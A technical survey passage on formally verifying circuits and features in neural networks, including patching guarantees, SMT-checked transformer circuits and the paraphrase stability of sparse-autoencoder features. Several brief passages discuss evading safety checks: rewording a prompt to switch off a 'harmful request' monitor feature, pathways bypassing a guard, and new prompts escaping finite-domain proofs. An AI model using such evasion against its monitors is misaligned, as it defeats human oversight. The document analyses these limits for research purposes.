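Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a region Z, made up of small boxes around a few images, in which every pixel may change by up to ε. Let f_G(z) be the network's output on input z. Let f_C(z | α) be the circuit's output when the components outside it are held at the values α. Their input guarantee fixes α, at zero in the experiments, and allows a tolerance δ:

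**for all z in Z: |f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ.**

Their patching guarantee instead keeps the input fixed at an image x and varies the components outside the circuit. Write α(z) for the values those components take when the whole network runs on z. Then

**for all z in Z: |f_C(x | α(z)) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ.**

All the replaced values come from the same z, so the proof doesn't have to cover combinations that the network never produces. A combined guarantee requires f_C(z | α(z′)) to stay within δ of f_G(z) for every z in one region and every z′ in another.

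### Joining two copies of the network

An ordinary verifier takes a single network, so Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network into one. The first copy is the whole network. In the second, only the circuit computes, and everything else is fixed at α. Both copies receive the same input, and the joined network outputs both results. The verifier then tries to prove that the results never differ by more than δ.

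For the patching guarantee, the copies receive different inputs. The whole network runs on z, the circuit runs on x, and extra connections carry the activations of components outside the circuit from the whole network's copy to the circuit's copy. The verifier compares the circuit's output with f_G(x), which is computed beforehand. The combined guarantee needs three copies, because the whole network must run on both z and z′.

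Joining copies of a network makes bound propagation less precise. If two identical copies each produce an output between 0 and 10, subtracting the ranges gives a difference between −10 and 10, although the true difference is always 0. *ReluDiff* (2020) makes this point about simple interval analysis. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that bounds neurons with straight lines and splits the problem into cases. These techniques reduce the imprecision but don't remove it.

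*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets, its tool was typically over 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN. A circuit patched with zeros is a pruned network, so the same method might help with circuit discovery. But Teuber and colleagues also prove that checking whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, as hard in the worst case as ordinary verification, so no method will be fast in every case.

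### The search and the four grades of minimality

The main algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first. It removes a component if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. The final circuit is therefore guaranteed to agree with the network.

A circuit that provably matches the whole network isn't necessarily small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network of six components. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 when an odd number of components are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output equals x₂.

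| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks agreement | All six, because v₁ is needed |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks agreement | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside this one agrees | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components agrees | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is only locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ can be removed together.

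For a network with 34 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six queries. The main algorithm makes one pass over the components, which takes 34 queries. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit and takes up to about 600 queries.

A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if agreement is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that agrees never breaks the agreement. If the final circuit contained a smaller one that agreed, the algorithm would already have removed every component found only in the larger circuit. When it tried to remove each one, the remaining components would still have included the smaller circuit and so, by monotonicity, would have agreed.

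Under zero-patching, which sets every component outside the circuit to zero, adding components to a circuit can make it match the network less well. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. The last term alone matches the network, but adding the first gives 2x. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in image classifiers, where a circuit's accuracy rose as they added components, peaked, and then fell. *Circuit Condensation* exhaustively checked seven language-model circuits for one task and found that five contained a smaller faithful subset.

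Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee is monotonic if the region for z′ contains the region for z and the values that some components take on one input can occur together with the values that other components take on any other input. The second condition is very restrictive. A second-layer neuron is a function of the first layer, so if every first-layer pattern could occur with every value of that neuron, the neuron would have to be constant over the region. Hadad and colleagues don't check this condition in their experiments.

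Monotonicity can fail without it. Suppose two neurons both equal the input z, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 0. Patching both neurons from the same z′ leaves the output at 0, so the empty circuit agrees with the full network. Patching only one changes the output to z − z′ or z′ − z, which can be as large as 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the algorithm therefore keeps both neurons, although neither is necessary.

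To look for the smallest circuit that agrees with the whole network, Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the network breaks agreement. Under monotonicity, every circuit that agrees must contain at least one component from each blocking set. No such circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest group that contains at least one component from each. If the verifier proves that this group itself agrees, it is cardinally minimal.

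They tried this on 50 images of handwritten digits, testing sets of up to three neurons, which can take more than 6,000 queries per image. The bound never exceeded the size of the circuit that the one-pass algorithm found, and sometimes equalled it. This is consistent with monotonicity but doesn't establish it. In the example with two equal neurons, each neuron is a blocking set, so the supposed lower bound is 2, but the true minimum is 0.

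### Results for changes to the input

Hadad and colleagues tested four small networks. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, takes a runway image and outputs a number for steering a taxiing aircraft. For each network they searched for at least 100 circuits, each from a batch of three images. For the classifiers, all three images in a batch belonged to the same class.

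| Dataset | Components | ε | Size, sampling | Sampled circuits that agree over the region | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

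The sampling method took less than a second per circuit. The proved circuits always agree with the whole network over the region, by construction, and are on average at most about a quarter larger than the sampled ones.

The sampling baseline is weak, however, because it tests circuits only on the three original images. Its low scores show that a circuit that matches the network on those images often stops matching it when the images are changed slightly, even if the changes are almost invisible. The scores don't show how a circuit would do if researchers had tested it on thousands of altered copies.

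The proved agreement is also fairly loose. For the classifiers, it covers only the correct class's score, which may differ from the network's by up to 2, or by up to 5 for traffic signs. The other scores can change freely, so the circuit may choose a different class from the network. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten MNIST scores to stay within 4 of the network's, the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

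Bounding only one score makes the circuits look smaller than they are. Ten of the 34 neurons in the MNIST network are outputs, and removing the nine for other classes cannot affect the correct class's score. If the search removes all nine, the average proved circuit keeps about 15 of the 24 hidden neurons.

For larger regions, circuit size partly reflects the limits of the verifier. With ε = 0.05, the average proved MNIST circuit has 28.8 neurons. That is more than the 25 left after removing the nine irrelevant outputs, so the verifier must have failed to prove some removals that change nothing. Each query had 45 seconds for splitting cases. At that limit, 34 queries take about 25 minutes, and the average run took 28 minutes, so most queries probably timed out. A component kept because of a timeout may be unnecessary, so the minimality theorems don't strictly apply to these circuits.

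### Results for changes outside the circuit

For the patching guarantee, Hadad and colleagues compared their method with zero-patching and mean-patching. On MNIST, with ε = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.5, the zero-patched circuits averaged 20.0 neurons, and 58% of these circuits satisfied the guarantee. The mean-patched circuits averaged 19.2 neurons, and 56% satisfied it. The circuits proved by their method averaged 17.0 neurons. On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 0.1, the proved circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each. The baseline percentages exclude checks that timed out, which were 12% on MNIST and 31% on CIFAR-10.

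The proved circuits can be smaller because this test is easy to pass when the region is small. The replacement activations come from slightly altered copies of the same image. A neuron may be essential for recognising a 7 but hardly vary among these copies. Replacing its value then has little effect, so the circuit can leave it out. As ε shrinks to zero, the replacements approach the original values, and even an empty circuit passes. The average proved MNIST circuit has 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 23.2 at ε = 0.05. In one run with the combined guarantee, the search removed every neuron, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that case as vacuous.

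The patching guarantee therefore shows only that small variations outside the circuit don't matter, and the components there may still matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a similar effect in a language model. When researchers swapped activations between two prompts with the same variable name, the test did not detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

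### From a circuit to an implication

The two-input network worked through earlier shows how a circuit can help prove that A implies B. In that network, b = 2·u1 − u2, feature A is on when h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5, and B is on when b is at least 0.4. If we take u1 as the circuit and patch u2 with zero, the circuit outputs 2·u1. Wherever A is on, u2 is at most 0.5, so the circuit's output is within 0.5 of b. The circuit's output is also at least 1 wherever A is on, so b is at least 0.5 and B is on.

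In general, if an implication holds for the circuit with a margin of at least δ, it also holds for the whole network. The tolerance depends on the region. Over the whole square, u2 can reach 1, so the tolerance rises to 1 and the same argument shows only that b ≥ 0. The proof is also simpler because A is read from h1 and h2, which patching doesn't change. If patching can change A's value, the proof must also bound that change and cover inputs on which A falls slightly below its threshold in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues bound only the network's final output, so their circuits could support conclusions about a class score but not yet about an internal feature.

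A proof can use any circuit that provably agrees with the network, so the circuit doesn't have to be unique. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits differed in structure but worked almost interchangeably, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify *the* mechanism.

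A circuit saves less computation than it first appears to, because proving that it agrees with the whole network requires the verifier to analyze both together each time it considers removing a component. For a single implication, verifying the whole network directly would usually take less computation. A circuit becomes worthwhile when there are many implications to prove over the same region, or when a person wants to study the components that remain.

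### The interventional reading of "given"

The patching guarantee is the closest published result to the interventional reading of "B given A", where researchers set A and observe B. Hadad and colleagues bound the effect of every replacement in a continuous range, rather than an average effect over a sample.

However, they intervene on everything *outside* the circuit to show that the output stays the same. In the two-input network, if A is on and we replace u2 with its value at any other point where A is on, b is still at least 0.5. If the replacement can come from anywhere in the square, B can switch off. For example, b is 1 at (0.75, 0.75), but replacing u2 with its value at (1, 0) lowers b to 0.

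The same construction could express an intervention on A. One copy of the network would run on z and the other on z′, and connections would carry the activations from which A is read from the first copy into the second. The verifier would then try to prove that B in the second copy is in T whenever A(z) is in S. Such a proof would also establish the ordinary implication, which is the case where z = z′. Hadad and colleagues do not run such a query.

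### Missing labels and small regions

The components of these circuits are numbered neurons and filters without concept labels. Hadad and colleagues come closest to interpreting one in an example with a picture of a bird, where the proved circuit contained one first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. On an altered copy of the picture, this filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where much of the alteration was. They suggest that the filter may help stabilise the circuit, but they present this only as an illustration. The example doesn't establish what the filter represents in other images. To state that A implies B, someone would still have to supply the readouts and test their labels.

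The regions are also too small to represent a concept, like the box around a single photograph of a bend. A 7 in different handwriting requires another search, which may return a different circuit.

Anani and colleagues' guarantee scales to much larger models, including ImageNet classifiers and the language model GPT-2. They run a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components it selects consistently. With 99.9% confidence, each of these components stays in the circuit if someone adds, deletes or swaps a limited number of examples. That limit was one example in their main image experiments. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the circuit agrees with the network on a new input, so it can't show that an implication that holds in one also holds in the other. For language models, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks what circuits compute,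 but on finite lists of prompts instead of continuous regions.

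## Quote closing and bracket tracking: circuit claims checked by a solver

Small continuous regions suit images, but text changes a whole token at a time. *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which Neel Somani posted in May 2026 and revised in July, studies circuits from language models, and each proof covers a finite list of token sequences. In the quote-closing task, the model has to end a quotation with the kind of mark that opened it, single or double. In the bracket-tracking task, it has to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. A short program can compute the right answer to either task, so nobody has to interpret an activation to say what the circuit should do.

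### Why transformers are hard to encode

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values, such as real numbers, that make a logical formula true. It can verify a property of a network if given the network's arithmetic and the negation of the property, because any values it finds are then a counterexample.

These solvers are most reliable on linear inequalities with a limited number of cases. A ReLU fits this description because it is linear on each side of zero, but standard attention does not. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying two lists of activations that both vary with the input. It turns the scores into weights with softmax, which uses exponentials and a division, and multiplies the weights by a third list of activations. Normalization, which keeps a transformer's activations at a steady scale, adds a square root and another division.

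Somani trained transformers with substitutes for most of these operations. Sparsemax replaces softmax. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Sparsemax is linear in the scores as long as the same tokens keep nonzero weights. Signed L1 BandNorm, a new normalization, controls the total size of the positive activations and of the negative ones without a square root. LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them, replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function.

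The products of activations remain. If the activations entering an attention layer are linear in the unknowns, the scores are quadratic and the layer's output is cubic. Each further attention layer triples the degree, so the degree could exceed half a million after the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2. Sparsemax also creates many cases. With 20 tokens to attend to, about a million different sets of tokens could have nonzero weight. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* describes an earlier exact method for sparsemax transformers as less scalable than approximate ones. Other researchers keep softmax and try to bound it more tightly. For example, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds the exact minimum of a weighted sum of attention weights when only each score's range is known.

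Better encodings can't remove the difficulty altogether. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether any input makes a given transformer encoder produce a specified result. They prove that no algorithm can answer this for every encoder in the idealized form theorists usually study. With fixed-width arithmetic the question becomes decidable, but in some settings the worst-case running time still grows at least exponentially. One can always decide a claim about a finite list of sequences by checking each one.

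The substitutes make the model somewhat worse. Somani trained a version the size of the smallest GPT-2, and its loss on ordinary web text was 3.330, compared with 3.134 for a standard model trained the same way. On a typical token, the altered model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability. The drop is 6% when sparsemax is the only change, and most of the full drop comes from BandNorm.

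### Four claims about a circuit

Somani's circuits consist of connections between large components, such as the attention output of a layer. Deleting a connection sets its contribution to zero. The proofs compare only the scores of the two candidate tokens. If a circuit gives the double quotation mark a score of 5, the single one 3 and the word "the" 9, it counts as choosing the double mark, even though a model with those scores would output "the".

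For quote closing, with D as the list of sequences, the four claims are:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a program | On every sequence in D, the circuit chooses the mark that matches the open one |
| Indifference to irrelevant content | Changing tokens that don't affect the answer never changes the choice |
| Necessity of each connection | Deleting any one connection changes the choice on at least one sequence in D |
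| Robustness | Changing each final activation by up to ε never changes the choice |

The claim of agreement contains a conditional feature guarantee for each kind of mark. Let b(x) be the circuit's score for the double mark minus its score for the single mark. Then the guarantee for double marks is

**for all x in D: if x contains an open double quotation mark, then b(x) > 0.**

Its condition comes from the text, so only b is a readout of the network. Robustness is closer to the original proposal because it puts the condition on activations. For any x in D with an open double mark, if each entry in a list of activations is within ε of the corresponding entry in the circuit's final activations on x, then the double mark scores higher.

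This covers infinitely many lists of activations, but only for the last step of the computation, where activations become token scores. In a model without normalization, that step is linear, so we can find the largest safe ε by hand. Suppose b is 3 on some prompt, and the absolute values of the weights that turn the final activations into b add up to 60. Changing each activation by up to ε can lower b by at most 60ε, so the choice is safe if ε is below 0.05.

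Two of the other claims are weaker than they may look. The indifference claim follows from the agreement claim, because the program's answer doesn't depend on irrelevant content. If a circuit agrees with the program, the necessity claim makes it locally minimal in Hadad and colleagues' sense, meaning that removing any single connection would break the agreement. Removing two or more at once might still preserve it. For a circuit with three connections, testing the four smaller circuits that keep one connection or none would settle this.

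### Encoding the circuit itself

The most direct method is to give the solver the circuit's own arithmetic. Somani did this with a transformer that had about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary, on tasks with 128 possible sequences each. The quote circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. The solver proved all four claims for both circuits.

These proofs cover the extracted circuits in exact arithmetic, but not the rest of the small model. Somani also ran the circuits on all 128 sequences to catch mistakes in the encoding.

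Robustness was the hardest claim to prove, because BandNorm applies different formulas in different cases. The verifier first checks whether the same case applies to all the allowed changes, and returns "unknown" if it can't confirm this. In one retrained model, exactly half of each task's sequences were close to the boundary between cases. Somani found no change that altered the model's choice, but the verifier could not prove that none existed. It could prove this for a comparable model without normalization.

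Direct encoding failed for circuits from a model the size of GPT-2. The formulas contain too many products and cases, and they grow with the width of the model, the length of the prompt and the number of connections. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly describes the methods of Gross and colleagues and Hadad and colleagues as limited to small models so far.

### Checking a surrogate

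When a circuit is too hard to encode for the solver, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate its outputs. The solver then compares this surrogate with a candidate program built from simple parts such as counters and toggles.

For bracket counting, the solver proved that a program and the surrogate agree on the whole domain. For quote tracking, it found a counterexample to a program that had matched all the examples used to select it. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program chose the double quotation mark, while the circuit's recorded behaviour and the surrogate both chose the single one. The program's answer looks correct, but the program was supposed to describe the circuit, and on this sequence it doesn't. No other program in the same restricted family matched the circuit everywhere, though a more complicated program might.

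The bracket proof is about the surrogate. Extending it to the circuit requires showing that the surrogate and the circuit make the same choice on every sequence in the domain. Extending it to the model also requires showing that the circuit and the model make the same choice on every sequence. When the domain is small enough, Somani checks the surrogate by running it and the circuit on every sequence. Those runs already give the circuit's choices, so one could compare them with the program's directly, without a surrogate or a solver. If the domain is too large for this and Somani checks only a sample, the surrogate may differ from the circuit on a sequence outside the sample, so the proof no longer covers the circuit.

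### Installing a program in the model

The July revision of *Towards Verifiable Transformers* gets a result at GPT-2's size by changing the model itself, rather than using a surrogate to describe a circuit from outside. An attention head determines which tokens to read from and then copies information from them. In selected heads, Somani replaces the first step with an explicit rule about tokens and their positions, which the model follows when it runs. A hypothetical example is "read from every earlier quotation mark".

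Somani needed several attempts to get the small transformers to use the rule. When Somani retrained them only to do the task well, they could learn to do it without the rule. Penalizing this by switching off heads one at a time could move the mechanism to another head. Somani eventually switched off heads both singly and together during training, and sometimes had to repeat this when a new path appeared.

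At GPT-2's size, Somani retrained only the weights with which the program heads copy information and froze the rest of the model. If we set those heads' contributions to zero, the retrained weights have no effect, so the model computes exactly what it did with the same heads switched off before retraining. Retraining therefore can't have created a new way around the program, though one that already existed could still be there.

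Somani also removed normalization from this model. During further training on about 1.3 billion tokens, Somani gradually replaced each varying standard deviation with a constant. Dividing by a constant is linear, so Somani could merge the division into the neighbouring weights.

The resulting quote circuit has three connections, and all four claims hold for it over 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to this circuit in the altered model and does not carry over to the original GPT-2. The full check took about 67 seconds. Fixing the prompt also fixes the program's choices and the sign of every LeakyReLU input, so the check requires only exact arithmetic on fractions and no search by the solver.

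The 1,280 prompts don't test whether the circuit works on new ones, because Somani used all of them to build it. Somani had first looked for circuits that would also pass on held-out prompts. Bracket circuits repeatedly failed on a single prompt. After Somani changed the selection rule to favour circuits with a larger worst-case margin, a bracket circuit passed, but it needed all 144 attention heads. The quote circuit got one test prompt wrong, which ended the attempt. Somani then pooled the development and test prompts to build the final circuit. If the 1,280 prompts had been a fresh random sample, a perfect score would have shown with 95% confidence that the circuit fails on fewer than about 0.23% of such prompts.

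### What a solver adds to running the model

Running the circuit on every prompt in a finite list shows whether it agrees with the program on that list. If it does, it also ignores irrelevant content in those prompts. Testing whether each of the three connections is necessary takes at most 3 × 1,280 = 3,840 more runs. Somani accepts that enumeration is enough to establish agreement on a small domain. Enumeration is better in one respect, because it tests the circuit as the computer runs it, including rounding.

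Somani defends the use of a solver on the grounds that it handles claims about all inputs, at least one input, and continuous changes in the same way, and returns a concrete counterexample when a claim is false. Of the four claims, only robustness covers cases that nobody could list. But in a model without normalization, the calculation shown earlier also settles that claim, with one division per prompt.

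A solver would be much more useful on a domain that is finite but too large to enumerate. For example, a template with ten gaps and 50 possible words for each gap produces about 10¹⁷ prompts. That is too many to run through a model, but a solver could in principle reason about all of them at once. However, the words in the gaps would then be unknowns, so attention would again multiply quantities that vary, and a solver can't yet handle that in a model of GPT-2's size.

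### Certificates that record measurements

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies the word "certified" to larger language models, including the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. It copies each of a model's layers, called blocks, into a simple, explicit format with the same weights. A certificate records how far the copy's outputs differ from the original's on a few prompts, and anyone can repeat the measurement. The longer TinyLlama test used ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. Andric states that the certificates are not guarantees about other inputs.

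A theorem in the paper, checked in the proof assistant Lean, bounds how much a model assembled from such copies can differ from the original. The bound is the sum of each block's error multiplied by the most that the later blocks could amplify it. The theorem requires an error limit for each block that holds on all inputs, but the certificates provide only errors measured on the test prompts.

The calculated amplification limits are also extremely loose, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five blocks that Andric reports in detail. If TinyLlama's other blocks are similar, the limits would allow an error of 0.002 in the first of its 22 blocks to grow to more than 10¹⁰⁰ by the end, while the largest error Andric observed was about 2. Gross and colleagues found that worst-case errors compounded in the same way in Max-of-K.

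### Guarantees about forbidden features

Somani argues more broadly that interpretability should aim to make models debuggable. Researchers would locate the mechanism behind a failure, edit it, and prove that the edit works and preserves other behaviour on a stated domain. Two of Somani's examples of useful guarantees are that a subcircuit "cannot activate a forbidden feature on domain D" and that a pathway can't bypass a guard unless a specific internal condition holds. The second is already a conditional feature guarantee, since for every x in D, if the condition is absent, the pathway doesn't bypass the guard. The first is the special case that has no condition, so the conclusion must hold for every input in D.

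Somani concedes that global safety proofs are out of reach, and compares the situation to that of the Chrome browser. Engineers can prove that particular routines in Chrome are memory-safe, meaning that they never read or write memory they shouldn't, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

The comparison with memory safety is a good reason to prefer narrow claims, but it makes finite-domain guarantees look stronger than they are. A proof of memory safety normally covers every input a routine can receive, and programmers can define memory safety exactly. A proof over 1,280 prompts covers only those prompts, so an attacker can get around it by writing a new prompt. Such a proof is sufficient if other software restricts the model to the listed prompts, for example with a menu of fixed questions. It can also serve as a regression test that checks whether an edit to the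 model has changed its behaviour on prompts that matter.

A guarantee about one subcircuit also does not prevent the rest of the model from activating the forbidden feature. Somani expects a formal search to find any bypass within the domain, but it can do so only if it includes the components that the bypass uses. The small transformers in which the mechanism moved to another head show that such a bypass can occur in practice.

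None of the circuits that Somani verified involves a forbidden feature. Quote closing and bracket tracking have exact definitions, and the proofs are about the circuits' choices between two tokens. A feature such as "deception" would bring back the risk of label errors.

### Testing a logical specification by intervention

In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), Lu, Schmidt and Zhao test whether a network's internal quantities match a logical specification. They trained a two-layer transformer to add one to a binary number. According to the specification, the network should copy each input bit, compute a carry that is 1 when all the lower bits are 1, and flip the copied bit if the carry is 1.

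For each of these three steps, they searched for a direction in the activations that encodes its result. They then took two inputs, replaced the first input's value along that direction with the second's, and checked whether the output changed as the specification predicts. On 16-bit numbers, the predictions were correct for 98% of copied-bit swaps, 96% of carry swaps and 97% of output-bit swaps. When they altered the specification's rule for the output bit, the rate for output-bit swaps fell to 52–54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

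This is good statistical evidence that the network follows the specification, but not a proof. It concerns the interventional reading of "B given A". Each swap that gave the wrong output is a counterexample to the claim that the specification describes the network exactly. Lu and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%; at 99%, only the copied bit on 8-bit numbers would have passed. Without swaps, the network answered every test number correctly, so the implication from input to output held on all of them.

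Lu and colleagues also trained linear probes, which identified the three quantities with at least 97% accuracy. But when they swapped activations along the probes' directions, only 68% to 82% of outputs changed as predicted. So a probe can be accurate enough to state a guarantee about a feature and still give the wrong direction for editing it.

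## Sparse features in GPT-2: how many survive a change of wording

Quote closing and bracket tracking have exact definitions, but most features that researchers read from language models don't. Many come from replacement networks (sparse autoencoders and transcoders). In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff study whether such features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A monitor that checks for a "harmful request" feature needs this stability, because otherwise a user could switch the feature off by choosing a synonym.

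### Overlap under three grades of paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff chose a target word in each test sentence and reworded the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, and a medium one replaces every content word before the target. In a major one, a language model rephrases the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features at the target word before and after the rewording.

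Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 14 of the 20 features stay, the two lists contain 26 different features and the index is 14/26, or 0.54. If five stay, it is 5/35, or 0.14. These are the averages across each model's layers:

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
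| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

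The paper's text highlights drops of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones. Those figures match the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, and that autoencoder did worse than any other replacement network in the study. In the worst layer of Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder, the drop for minor paraphrases was 38%.

The figures in the table may also overstate how much an actual paraphrase changes the features. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that its paraphrases produce at the target word, and drew a box from the lowest to the highest value of each activation. They then searched the box for the point with the lowest overlap. GPT-2 has 768 activations per token at each layer, so even two paraphrases that differ in all of them span a box with 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of those corners come from a sentence.

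The paper's opening example has this problem. In a request to "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" concern biology. Ladner and Althoff present a synonym swap, such as "somebody" for "someone", as enough to remove all four. But they found the point without them by searching the box, and they don't report whether any rewording has the same effect.

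### Bounding the replacement error with zonotopes

A search can show that the overlap falls at least this far, but it can't rule out a larger fall. To do that, Ladner and Althoff use a verifier called CORA, which represents a region of activations as a zonotope.

A zonotope describes each activation as a fixed value plus multiples of some unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Activations can share unknowns, so a zonotope, unlike a box, can represent how they rise and fall together. Weighted sums of activations keep this form exactly, but a ReLU doesn't, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line and adds a new unknown to cover the error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also describes this step.

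The verifier computes δ, the bound on replacement error described earlier, by subtracting the zonotope for a transcoder's output from the zonotope for the layer that the transcoder replaces. For an autoencoder, it compares the reconstructed activations with the originals.

A small example shows why the shared unknowns help. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x), its replacement computes 0.9 × ReLU(x), and x lies between −1 and 1. The true difference never exceeds 0.1. Ranges alone allow the layer to output 1 while the replacement outputs 0, so they give a bound of 1. The zonotopes are

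layer: 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁
replacement: 0.45x + 0.225 + 0.225e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the new unknowns. The difference is 0.05x + 0.025 + 0.25e₁ − 0.225e₂, which is at most 0.55. Most of the dependence on x cancels, but the two error terms don't, because the verifier treats them as unrelated. If x lies between 0.5 and 1 instead, both functions are straight lines, so there are no error terms and the bound is exactly 0.1. Smaller regions therefore tend to give much tighter bounds.

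GPT-2's autoencoders and transcoders have 24,576 features. Handling a zonotope of that width would take a lot of time and memory, but each replacement network has only one nonlinear step, between two weighted sums. Once the verifier has chosen a straight line for each feature, it can combine the lines and weighted sums into a single 768-by-768 matrix. This cuts both time and memory by a factor of about 32. The median time per sentence and layer was 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

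### Replacement error in later layers

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the median proved δ for the autoencoder is below 1. Ladner and Althoff note that paraphrasing can change the model's own activations by about as much. The error grows in later layers, where they judge it too large for meaningful interpretation. Looser verifier bounds explain only part of the growth, because the errors their search actually found grow too.

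They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 to make it easier to verify. During training, they propagated a region of activations instead of a single point and penalized the size of the resulting set of errors. This reduced the median proved δ by about 90%, to roughly 50.

The improvement depends on the size of the region. In a separate test, they allowed every activation to move by the same amount, with these median bounds:

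| Each activation may move by | δ, standard autoencoder | δ, retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the smallest region, the retrained autoencoder has the worse bound because retraining makes it somewhat less accurate on the original sentences. In the largest region, both bounds are too loose to be useful.

A δ of 50 is still large for a proof about rebuilt activations. Suppose B is a weighted sum of 768 rebuilt activations, with weights of equal size and a weight vector of length one. If every activation is off by 50 in the least favourable direction, B is off by 50 × √768, or nearly 1,400, so the proof would need a margin at least that large.

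Computing a guarantee's features from the original activations avoids this problem. But Ladner and Althoff point out that stability alone isn't enough. An autoencoder with very large constants could keep the same features active on every input, making them perfectly stable but unrelated to what the model does.

### Features that provably stay in the top 20

The same box also gives a guarantee about individual features. Before the ReLU, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so the verifier can compute its exact lowest and highest values over the box.

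Suppose we want to know which of the top K features are certain to stay there. The worst case for a feature is that it takes its lowest value while every rival takes its highest. It still stays in the top K if **fewer than K other features can reach its lowest value**. Here is an example with K = 2:

| Feature | On the original sentence | Lowest in the box | Highest in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
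| P | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 5.8 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 5.5 |

P and Q are the original top two. Neither Q nor R can reach 6, so P is certain to stay. Both P and R can exceed 4, so the test can't guarantee that Q stays.

If s features are certain to stay, the old and new lists share at least s features. Each list has K entries, so together they contain at most 2K − s different features, and the overlap is at least

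**s / (2K − s).**

In the example this is 1/3. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6, Ladner and Althoff could prove only that two or three of the top 20 features stay, which guarantees an overlap of at least 2/38 to 3/37, or about 0.05 to 0.08. Retraining raised the bound only slightly, even though the replacement error was much smaller.

The test can miss features that do stay. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Ladner and Althoff describe it as both. The features depend on the same activations, so one feature may never be at its weakest when the others are at their strongest. Suppose one feature has strength h + 1 and another has strength h, where h lies between 0 and 2. The first is always stronger, but with K = 1 the test fails because the first feature's lowest strength, 1, is below the second's highest, 2.

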